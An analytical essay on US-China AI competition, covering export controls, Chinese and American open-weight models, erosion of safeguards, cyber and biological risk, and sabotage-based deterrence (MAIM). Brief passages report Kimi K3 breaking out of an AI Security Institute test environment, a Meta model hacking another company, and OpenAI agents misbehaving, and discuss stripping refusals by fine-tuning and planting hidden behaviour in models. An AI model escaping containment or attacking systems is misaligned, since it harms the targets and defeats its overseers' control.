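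### American law and Communist Party rule

American companies can refuse the government and take it to court. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic brought two lawsuits. An appeals court declined to suspend the label, but a federal judge paused it with an injunction, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). So a contract can restrain the government, and a court can protect a company that enforces it, though Anthropic's protection was incomplete and the case was still going on in July.

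Courts played no visible part in ending the ban on Fable and Mythos. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter under a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Such a letter can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem, but it obeyed the same evening. Reversing the decision took 18 days of negotiation. If AI ever makes several months' progress in a week, a legal challenge that takes half a year will come far too late.

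Chinese companies have much less room to refuse. The Communist Party commands the army directly, and the courts answer to the Party. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. A Chinese laboratory that denied its models to the military would be unlikely to win in court. Beijing would therefore have less need to nationalise laboratories, since it could direct them while they stayed private.

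Concentrated control would be more dangerous under the Party from the start, because its leaders already face few outside checks. They do face some from inside, since even Xi Jinping depends on generals, police officers, censors and provincial officials, but AI workers could make many of these people unnecessary. Forethought says its account of the danger applies to autocracies too, although it designed its safeguards for democracies. Senior Party members who would never accept an independent court might still want several people to share command of a robot army, if only to protect themselves.

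The American advantage also depends on people, because an injunction works when officials and soldiers obey it. If AI systems replaced them and followed the president's orders over a judge's, the constitution could fail to protect anyone even if its text stayed the same.

### What would other countries get?

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but the ban still covered every foreign national, so British users lost the model along with everyone else. Good relations with Washington and useful technical expertise did not secure reliable access.

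Many businesses might not know they depended on a restricted model. National Law Review warns that company software can send requests to one automatically, through a supplier's product or an agent that always picks the newest version. A foreign hospital or bank could lose part of its computer system because of an order that did not name it. Governments could ask American suppliers for contracts that include a notice period and an automatic fallback to an older model. These would reduce the disruption, but they could not override an American export order.

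Dependence on China would look different. According to JPMorganChase, China's strategy is to spread cheap, "good enough" models and become the preferred supplier of infrastructure across much of the developing world. Beijing can't switch off an open model that a country has already downloaded, but it could withhold chips, repairs and later versions. A government that had built its public services around Chinese equipment would also find it expensive to switch suppliers.

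Countries with more money could seek a share of control. Researchers at Forethought have explored a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that launched a network of communications satellites in the 1960s. It would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, with rules for membership and voting. This would give allies more than Amodei's "entente", which offers shared benefits that a country without a vote could lose. Washington would be hard to persuade, because an administration that wants dominance has little reason to let other governments outvote it unless it needs something they have.

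Some countries without frontier models have something the United States needs, such as Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment or the large data centres in Malaysia and Thailand. Each country is easy to pressure when it negotiates alone, as the Senate bills aimed at the Dutch and Japanese governments show. Together they could offer to cooperate on export controls in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.

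They could also build a model of their own. Several rich countries could share the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but data centres costing hundreds of billions would be much harder to fund, and the countries would still need American-designed chips. They could gain some independence without matching the frontier. If a coalition ran a model about six months behind the frontier on its own computers, its members could get through another 18-day ban with slower work and some inconvenience. The model would protect them much less during an intelligence explosion, when being six months behind could make it obsolete.

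A US-China duopoly might treat countries that rely on foreign AI better than an American monopoly would, because those countries could threaten to switch suppliers. They would lose that bargaining power if Washington and Beijing agreed to keep the strongest systems to themselves. Such an agreement might make the world safer from rogue laboratories, but other governments would still have good reason to demand a part in negotiating it.

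## What would a world of widely available open models look like?

A government that fears losing access to American or Chinese AI can already download a model that is only months behind the best, and keep it. If companies keep publishing models this close to the frontier, no government will be able to decide who may use advanced AI. Power will then depend less on owning the best model than on being able to run a good one at scale.

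### Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights

Releasing an open model can make an unknown company famous. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the world in January 2025. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention R1 received showed other Chinese start-ups that publishing their weights could help them find investors and recruit talent. Alibaba has another motive, because developers who build on its Qwen models may later rent its cloud servers.

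Publishing a model's weights also saves chips. A company that sells access to a model has to run it on its own hardware, and Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips to do much of that while also training their next models. Once the weights are public, customers and foreign cloud companies can provide the hardware. The laboratory gives up revenue, but far more people use its model than it could have served itself. American export controls have therefore probably made Chinese AI more open, which their designers are unlikely to have wanted.

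Beijing has encouraged openness without committing itself to it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese open models would keep coming. Webster points out that the open-source phrase dates from China's 2017 AI plan, before today's language models existed, and that Xi's next point was the need for security and control. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but didn't, presumably because it thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Those benefits include goodwill abroad and pressure on American companies' high prices.

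### How widely people use them

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models. Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular family. By August 2026, people had downloaded its models 3 billion times and other developers had made more than 300,000 modified versions, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

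Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company may download the same model every time it starts a server, and a single download may serve thousands of people or nobody. Vercel, an American company that hosts software for developers, has better data. DeepSeek's share of AI use on Vercel's platform rose from 1% in April 2026, the month DeepSeek released V4, to 23% in June. Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that DeepSeek's share of spending stayed in the low single digits. If that share was 3%, the same amount of use cost about a tenth as much with DeepSeek as with the average competitor.

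Many American companies use Chinese models alongside American ones. The delivery company DoorDash sends its hardest tasks to Anthropic's Fable and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and says this works better and costs less than using two Anthropic models. Staff at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, use American models for high-stakes work and often use DeepSeek or Zhipu for other tasks.

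These are technology companies, though, and more cautious businesses may behave differently. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM report, thinks people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Chinese models at all, even on their own computers. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison traces the problem to secret training data. A buyer who can inspect a model's weights but not its training data can't be certain that the model won't add hidden weaknesses to the code it writes.

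### America's open models

American and European companies built the first widely used open models, and Meta's Llama was the best known until Qwen replaced it in 2025. Chinese companies published the strongest open models in 2026, although OpenAI's GPT-OSS had been good enough for Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* to suggest that the United States might have the smartest ones again that year, even if far fewer people used them.

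Meta tried again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. Reports differ on whether it also planned to release the weights of its stronger model, Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, while Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reports that Spark would remain closed. Whether Spark is open matters because a laptop model can spread American technology but is unlikely to compete with Kimi K3 on hard tasks.

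On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay defending openness. According to TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026), he wants the United States to compete with China, prevent "government tyranny" over AI and make superintelligence available to everyone, and he presents open-weight models as part of the solution. He also complained that American restrictions help foreign laboratories, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Critics ridiculed his prediction that everyone would soon have "invention superpowers", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

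Zuckerberg's essay calls concentrated control the biggest risk from AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg has a commercial reason to favour free models. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Every good free model also makes theirs harder to sell. But his warning deserves an answer whatever his motives, because in June 2026 one letter from the Commerce Department had cut off every user of Fable.

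### Free models, expensive chips

If the best open model stays about six months behind the best closed one, a hospital, a small company or a foreign ministry could have AI nearly as good as anyone's for the cost of running it. A government could forbid its citizens to use the model, but copies would remain online even if the developer withdrew its own, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* observes.

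Kimi K3 is free, but running it takes many chips. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 0.141 terabytes, so loading one copy of the model takes 20 chips. Webster estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. An organisation with 40 H200s could run two copies, while a cloud company with 100,000 could run 5,000. Each copy can serve many people at once, but the cloud company would still get 2,500 times as much work from the same model.

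Better designs make AI cheaper for everyone without changing that ratio. Z.AI says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If a new model needed a quarter as many chips as K3, the small organisation could run eight copies and the cloud company 20,000.

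Open weights therefore narrow the differences in power only for some tasks. In research, weapons design or running an economy, the side with more chips still has an advantage because it can do more work. But a single copy may be enough for a criminal who needs one piece of dangerous advice. Open models could leave the strongest countries as dominant as before while giving small groups abilities they never had.

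Two other advantages, private data and deployment, would matter more if everybody had the same models. A bank with decades of its own records can adapt a free model in ways its competitors can't copy. Deployment is the slow work of building AI into factories, offices and armies. China's AI Plus policy, which sets targets for adoption, is well suited to competing on deployment.

### Colin Kahl's divided world

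In January 2026 Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief under Biden, described in Foreign Affairs an outcome between American dominance and a world of open models. He thinks AI competition is splitting into several contests: over the best models, computing infrastructure, whose technology and standards the world adopts, and AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. A country that leads in one does not necessarily lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly less advanced technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories.

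The American half of this forecast is based on compute. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. With identical models, the Americans could run about seven times as many copies. Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and Kahl expected this to make a divided outcome more likely, because "good enough" chips would help Chinese companies spread their technology without letting them catch up at the frontier.

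Events since then mostly fit his forecast. DeepSeek has a large share of use on Vercel but a tiny share of spending, as one would expect if Chinese companies supplied cheap AI while American ones earned the money. DoorDash's arrangement shows the same division on a smaller scale, although it involves Chinese technology spreading inside the United States as well as in poorer countries.

Chinese companies may not settle for the cheaper half of the market, however. Alibaba plans to compete in advanced services: it has made AGI its primary goal and wants 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Kahl's forecast also assumes that the American lead stays modest. If AI began to speed up its own development, America's extra chips could widen its lead from several months to one that Chinese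 models' low prices could no longer make up for.

### What happens to the safeguards

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, check questions and answers with separate filters, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. The filters and account controls work only on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when someone runs an open model elsewhere. The refusals are part of the model's weights, but users can weaken them with further training, much as they can teach the model a new specialty. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

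Leaving dangerous skills out of a model is harder to undo than training it to refuse. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks that removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says that no method can eliminate the risk. A determined user could train the missing skill back in. The companies also claim to have made their models better at defence, but a model that can find a weakness to repair it can often help someone exploit it.

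Open release would also make an accident harder to stop. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved that summer, the company could switch them off because they ran on its own computers, but nobody could switch off every copy of an open model.

### How long do defenders have?

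Closed models have usually acquired dangerous skills before open ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber skills. With that lag, an open model matching Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026, would have appeared in October or November.

Defenders can't use all of this time. Only organisations with access to the closed model can use it to search their software for flaws. Software makers then have to write fixes, and everyone else has to install them, which a small hospital or water company may not do for months. The lag also varies. In July, CAISI estimated it at only about four months, so a defender who counted on seven could be three months late.

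Criminals are already using open models for less advanced attacks, without waiting for those models to reach the frontier. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. The attacks might still have succeeded without DeepSeek, because the hackers might have used another model or done the work themselves.

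Having more chips could help defenders. A large software company can run thousands of copies of a model to look for weaknesses, while a criminal group may be able to afford only a few. But the defender has to find nearly all the serious weaknesses, because an attacker needs only one that remains. Widely available AI is likely to do the most harm to organisations too small to look for their own weaknesses.

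### Could an open model help a beginner make a biological weapon?

Many researchers worry more about biological misuse than about hacking, because people can't be treated as quickly as software can be patched. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

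The result is reassuring about the mid-2025 models in the trial. Most people failed with or without AI, probably because laboratory work takes practical skill that written advice can't easily replace. But if the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages mean that only four people succeeded with AI and five without it. A trial with so few successes can easily miss a real benefit, and a trial of beginners can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

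The age of the models is a larger problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, so by the spring of 2026 anyone could download a model with roughly mid-2025 abilities, and stronger ones have followed. The trial therefore provides some evidence about the open models available early in 2026, but little about those of 2027. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' biological abilities to soon follow their cyber abilities to the point where "it's actually possible to do harm".

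### The case for open models

Open models are the most reliable protection against a monopoly on AI. If one company or government owns the only good system, it can raise the price, cut off its critics or refuse to serve a whole country. A free model six months older limits how badly the owner can treat its customers, because they can switch to it. Open models would also make it harder to carry out the kind of coup Forethought describes, since legislators, journalists and soldiers outside the plot would have capable AI of their own.

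Outsiders can also examine an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can study its internal workings, run tests without the developer's permission and repeat each other's results on the same version. This would help auditors look for hidden loyalties, though they could still miss some if the training data stayed secret.

Publication also makes winning the race less valuable, because rivals get the same abilities sooner. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that makes it easier for evenly matched rivals to pause.

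A shorter lead would also change what investors will fund. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until an open model matches it. With a six-month lead it earns $1.2 billion, but with a four-month lead it earns only $800 million, which is less than it cost to train. Developers would then have a reason to train smaller models, which might slow progress at the frontier, and to keep their best models secret.

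But open models also increase the number of people who can work on dangerous systems, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors mean more risk. A careful leader gains little from pausing if someone less careful can download a recent model and continue the work. The two effects oppose each other, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

Whether to publish a model should therefore depend mainly on what it can do. Wide access to a model that writes software and summarises contracts has large benefits, and most mistakes can be corrected. If a model could help a few people start a pandemic, a single misuse could outweigh all those benefits, and the developer could never take the model back. But developers have to decide before they know everything that other people will be able to make the model do.

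### Will China keep its models open?

Chinese officials began to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models in the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Claude Mythos had alarmed officials, who feared that Washington might use it against China. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers could publish basic tools after a simple filing but would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models private or inside the country.

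On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) checked which existing models would meet at least one of them.

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
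|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None. The largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten in performance, use, safety or another measure | Depends on which ranking officials choose |

The models from DeepSeek, Z.AI and the phone maker Xiaomi all had fewer than 2 trillion parameters, but their next models could well exceed that limit. A company might also deliberately stay just under it, since developers choose how many parameters a model has. The top-ten test is much harder to avoid and gives officials wide discretion.

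The draft would also restrict models trained on "important data", which officials define broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. Developers could avoid this restriction if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and they met several other conditions, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the changes.

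These controls do not ban open models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that weights that are already public would be exempt, and that the ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but a temporary requirement to register exports took effect immediately. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have reportedly registered and received permission for open releases, according to a social media account linked to state television and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

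Still, the rules would give Chinese companies a reason to keep their weights private. A company would need an export licence to publish a restricted model, but not to sell access to it over the internet. The rules would also let Beijing stop a particular release without announcing a change of policy.

Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, private when it launched the model on 16 November, but promised to release smaller models in the series soon. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Company strategy probably explains Alibaba's decision better than the draft rules do, because Alibaba had already kept its best model private by April, and Transpacifica attributed that earlier decision to strategy. Alibaba owns a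 large cloud business and designs its own chips, so it can serve customers itself and earns more if they cannot run its best model elsewhere. DeepSeek and Moonshot have more to gain from open weights, which let others run the models on their own hardware. More Chinese companies may keep their best models private as they acquire more chips.

American policy could also reduce the supply of strong open models. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, may not appear until around the middle of 2027. Z.AI has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware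 can support long training runs close to Western standards, according to *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) from the American broadcaster VOA, which now uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general. If Chinese hardware can't support such runs, open models will fall further behind and defenders will have more time.

Washington has fewer ways to deal with models that are already public. Some American experts want the government to regulate the use of Chinese AI, and the Treasury has threatened sanctions over distillation. Such measures could drive Chinese models out of American companies and cloud services, but businesses like DoorDash would then face higher bills. The measures wouldn't stop a hacker from using a copy of a Chinese model or lead Indonesia to pay more for an American model.

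Most likely, open models will keep improving while the strongest Chinese ones increasingly stay closed. GLM-5.5 should be an early test because, at roughly 3 trillion parameters, it would need a licence under the draft rules before Z.AI could publish its weights. A quick approval would suggest Beijing still values wide adoption more than control. If Z.AI sold access instead, outsiders would need to know whether it had applied for a licence to tell a government ban from a business decision.

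## Could the rivalry settle into deterrence, or end in war?

A government that is falling behind in AI can sabotage the leader's project, as well as copy its models or buy smuggled chips. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this threat could keep the peace, because neither the United States nor China would dare to make a bid for superintelligence if the other could sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply.

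### From espionage to air strikes

The theory assumes that governments would find a rival's superintelligence intolerable whether or not the rival could control it. The rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage if it kept control, and every country would be in danger if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect governments to disrupt a threatening project before its developers can finish it, starting with the mildest methods.

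| Step | What the saboteur does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns what the rival is building and where | Spies may not understand what a new model can do |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to spoil a training run | The developer can go back to an earlier saved version |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a data centre's cooling or power supply | The victim may treat it as an attack on vital infrastructure |
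| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or power stations | There may be hundreds of targets, in a country with nuclear weapons |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | This is close to ordinary war |

Starting with milder methods gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out what works before risking more. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) reviewed the debate and added some more extreme steps. China might pay American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It might also assassinate leading researchers, or explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to ruin electronics across the continent with an electromagnetic pulse. Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the methods get more extreme.

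*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, argues that frontier AI is unusually easy to attack. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind.

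### Why it isn't like nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a government that sees no attack coming can safely wait, because its submarines and hidden missiles would survive a first strike. Waiting is dangerous under MAIM, since a government that acts too late may face a superintelligence it can no longer stop. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr makes this point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026. He argues that the Cold War didn't turn into open war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy.

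Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it refutes the theory. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than to nuclear retaliation, and say critics have judged it by the wrong standard. The comparison is imperfect, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the United States and China both have them.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) compared the theory with seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. It concluded that AI sabotage clearly lacked four and might lack the other three. Some of these features matter less if sabotage is pre-emptive. For example, a government can fear attacks on its data centres without knowing who would carry them out. But any version of the theory requires each side to notice a dangerous project and know when it has gone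 too far.

### Could rivals see a bid for superintelligence?

Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch. Satellites can also find a huge data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Wildeford and Delaney add that future developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility its main objection to the theory.

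Even a spy inside the laboratory might not know enough about a model's abilities. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when people give it better tools. The Hugging Face breach supports his point, because Chinese intelligence is unlikely to have understood OpenAI's model better than OpenAI did.

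Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but can get them only if its rival already takes the threat seriously. The government could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would create a much wider dispute.

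Each side also has to know what would provoke the other. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. This is a sensible place to look for one, since such a fleet could start an intelligence explosion. But laboratories approach full autonomy gradually, and there may be no clear moment when they reach it. A country could move forward in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

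Another concern, raised by Abecassis, is that an intelligence explosion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have automated research taking months to years to reach superintelligence. If that is right, a government with good spies would have time to act, though perhaps not to negotiate first.

They also argue that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. The example is a good one, but rivals can simply avoid such an attack. Every leading laboratory wants to automate more of its research, so a vague prohibition would leave governments arguing over how much automation was too much.

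### Would sabotage work?

Sabotage would most likely only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice tampering early and return to the last good version. Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only about 11% of those within its reach.

If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a laboratory's chips, and progress were proportional to the number of chips, a year's work would take about six weeks longer. To delay that work by six months, the attacker would have to disable a third of the chips and keep them disabled. A laboratory that could borrow or buy replacements would recover sooner. Attacks on a shared weak point, such as a power station, could do more damage at once, but the victim would be more likely to work out who was responsible.

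Delaney suggests that instead of stopping the training, China could insert hidden malicious behaviour into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American generals might then refuse to trust the model with anything important, which would reduce its military value. But tampering could also make a powerful model harder for anyone to control.

A six-month delay may not be enough to discourage a government that expects to rule the world or lose everything. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

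To deter such a country, the attacker would have to threaten something beyond the project. Deterrence by denial means threatening to make an action fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening harm that would outweigh the benefits even if the action succeeded. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to shift from denial to punishment, which tends to be less stable and more likely to escalate.

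Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping superintelligence. Governments could attack only the most dangerous methods, giving developers a reason to choose safer ones. A country determined to continue would have to divert money from research to bunkers and security. If it also refused to talk, its rivals would know that it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would press on against such a determined response. But if one did, the next steps could include war, which MAIM is meant to prevent.

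### Would a government carry out its threat?

China would have to convince Washington that it was willing to attack the United States over an AI system. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of ambiguous threat to show that vagueness deters. If this ambiguity protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres by making China hesitate to sabotage them.

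Mazarr goes further and says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He doubts that either would start a war based on uncertain intelligence about a rival's models. His objection is stronger against a campaign to destroy a whole AI industry than against quiet hacking of one laboratory, which is much easier and already a normal part of relations between the two countries.

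Delaney's review gives rough odds for the whole chain of events, taking the United States as the leader:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months.
- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

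Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which is his estimate of the chance that MAIM will prove an accurate description of the world. The first two steps have a combined probability of 42%, so his figures also imply a 17% chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down, compared with the 25% chance that it does. Not all of those confrontations would lead to a major war, and the numbers are one analyst's guesses.

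Backing down could be politically difficult even if it were wise. An American president might look weak for giving in to Chinese threats, although he could say he had slowed development because of his own safety concerns. China could make backing down easier by limiting its own AI at the same time. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American laboratories while its own raced ahead.

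### How a war could start

States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked while they still could. Rendall and colleagues think the same could happen with AI, especially if the rival's models were visibly in an intelligence explosion. They point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles close to its coast.

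An attack could also come from a country further behind than China. China has good laboratories and could hope to follow an American breakthrough within months, but Russia has little chance of doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A deal between the US and China would not remove that danger, and might increase it if Russia believed they were dividing control of the future between them.

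War could also begin because the two sides disagreed about who was stronger. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but they have no comparable way to measure AI capability. DeepSeek's and the US government's estimates of how far V4 Pro is behind the American frontier already differ by months. If opposing generals disagreed as widely about military AI systems, both might expect to win a war. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could cripple one side's forces before a confrontation, and its leaders, unaware of the damage, might enter it with false confidence.

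Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to correct such mistakes. A weaker nuclear power that feared losing its missiles in a sudden strike might let AI decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions addresses part of this problem, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit.

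A human who formally makes the decision may also rely too heavily on the AI's recommendation. AI can be calmer and better informed than a frightened general, but it can miss things that people grasp intuitively. The strategist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Enemies could also learn to deceive an AI with carefully chosen inputs.

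Taiwan combines these dangers because Beijing claims the island, the United States might defend it, and its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese blockade could cut off the supply that American laboratories depend on. It would hurt China's AI industry less than America's, because export controls have already kept the best of those chips from China. This makes a blockade more tempting than if both sides could buy freely, though China would still face huge economic losses and possibly war with the United States.

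A blockade would be a poor way to stop an intelligence explosion that had already begun, because existing data centres would keep running. It would slow American AI most if it came years earlier, when nobody could be sure that superintelligence was close. So a leader who believed in the danger might see a reason to move sooner. More probably, a crisis over Taiwan would begin for the usual political reasons and AI would make it worse. Delaney observes that Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island.

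### Reasons to expect restraint

The best protection against a preventive war may be that leaders don't believe in superintelligence. The US and Chinese governments have both dismissed warnings about it, and a government that regards superintelligence as science fiction won't risk nuclear war to stop it.

RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examine which conditions would tempt states to attack and how far the race for AGI meets them, in an early version titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and the later *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They think preventive war is much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. According to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 430*, they conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

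Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in telling policymakers how powerful AI could become. Those who understand might be more willing to attack a rival's laboratories, but those who don't are unlikely to guard against losing control of their own AI. Keeping them ignorant seems worse, partly because it can't last. If officials found out during an intelligence explosion, they would have only weeks to make decisions they could have spent years discussing.

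Some signs already suggest that Chinese attitudes could change. Early in 2026 Mazarr reported that Chinese experts did not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. They expected a gradual contest in which widespread use of AI mattered as much as having the best models. Later that year a single model, Claude Mythos, alarmed Beijing, although its reaction fell far short of planning air strikes.

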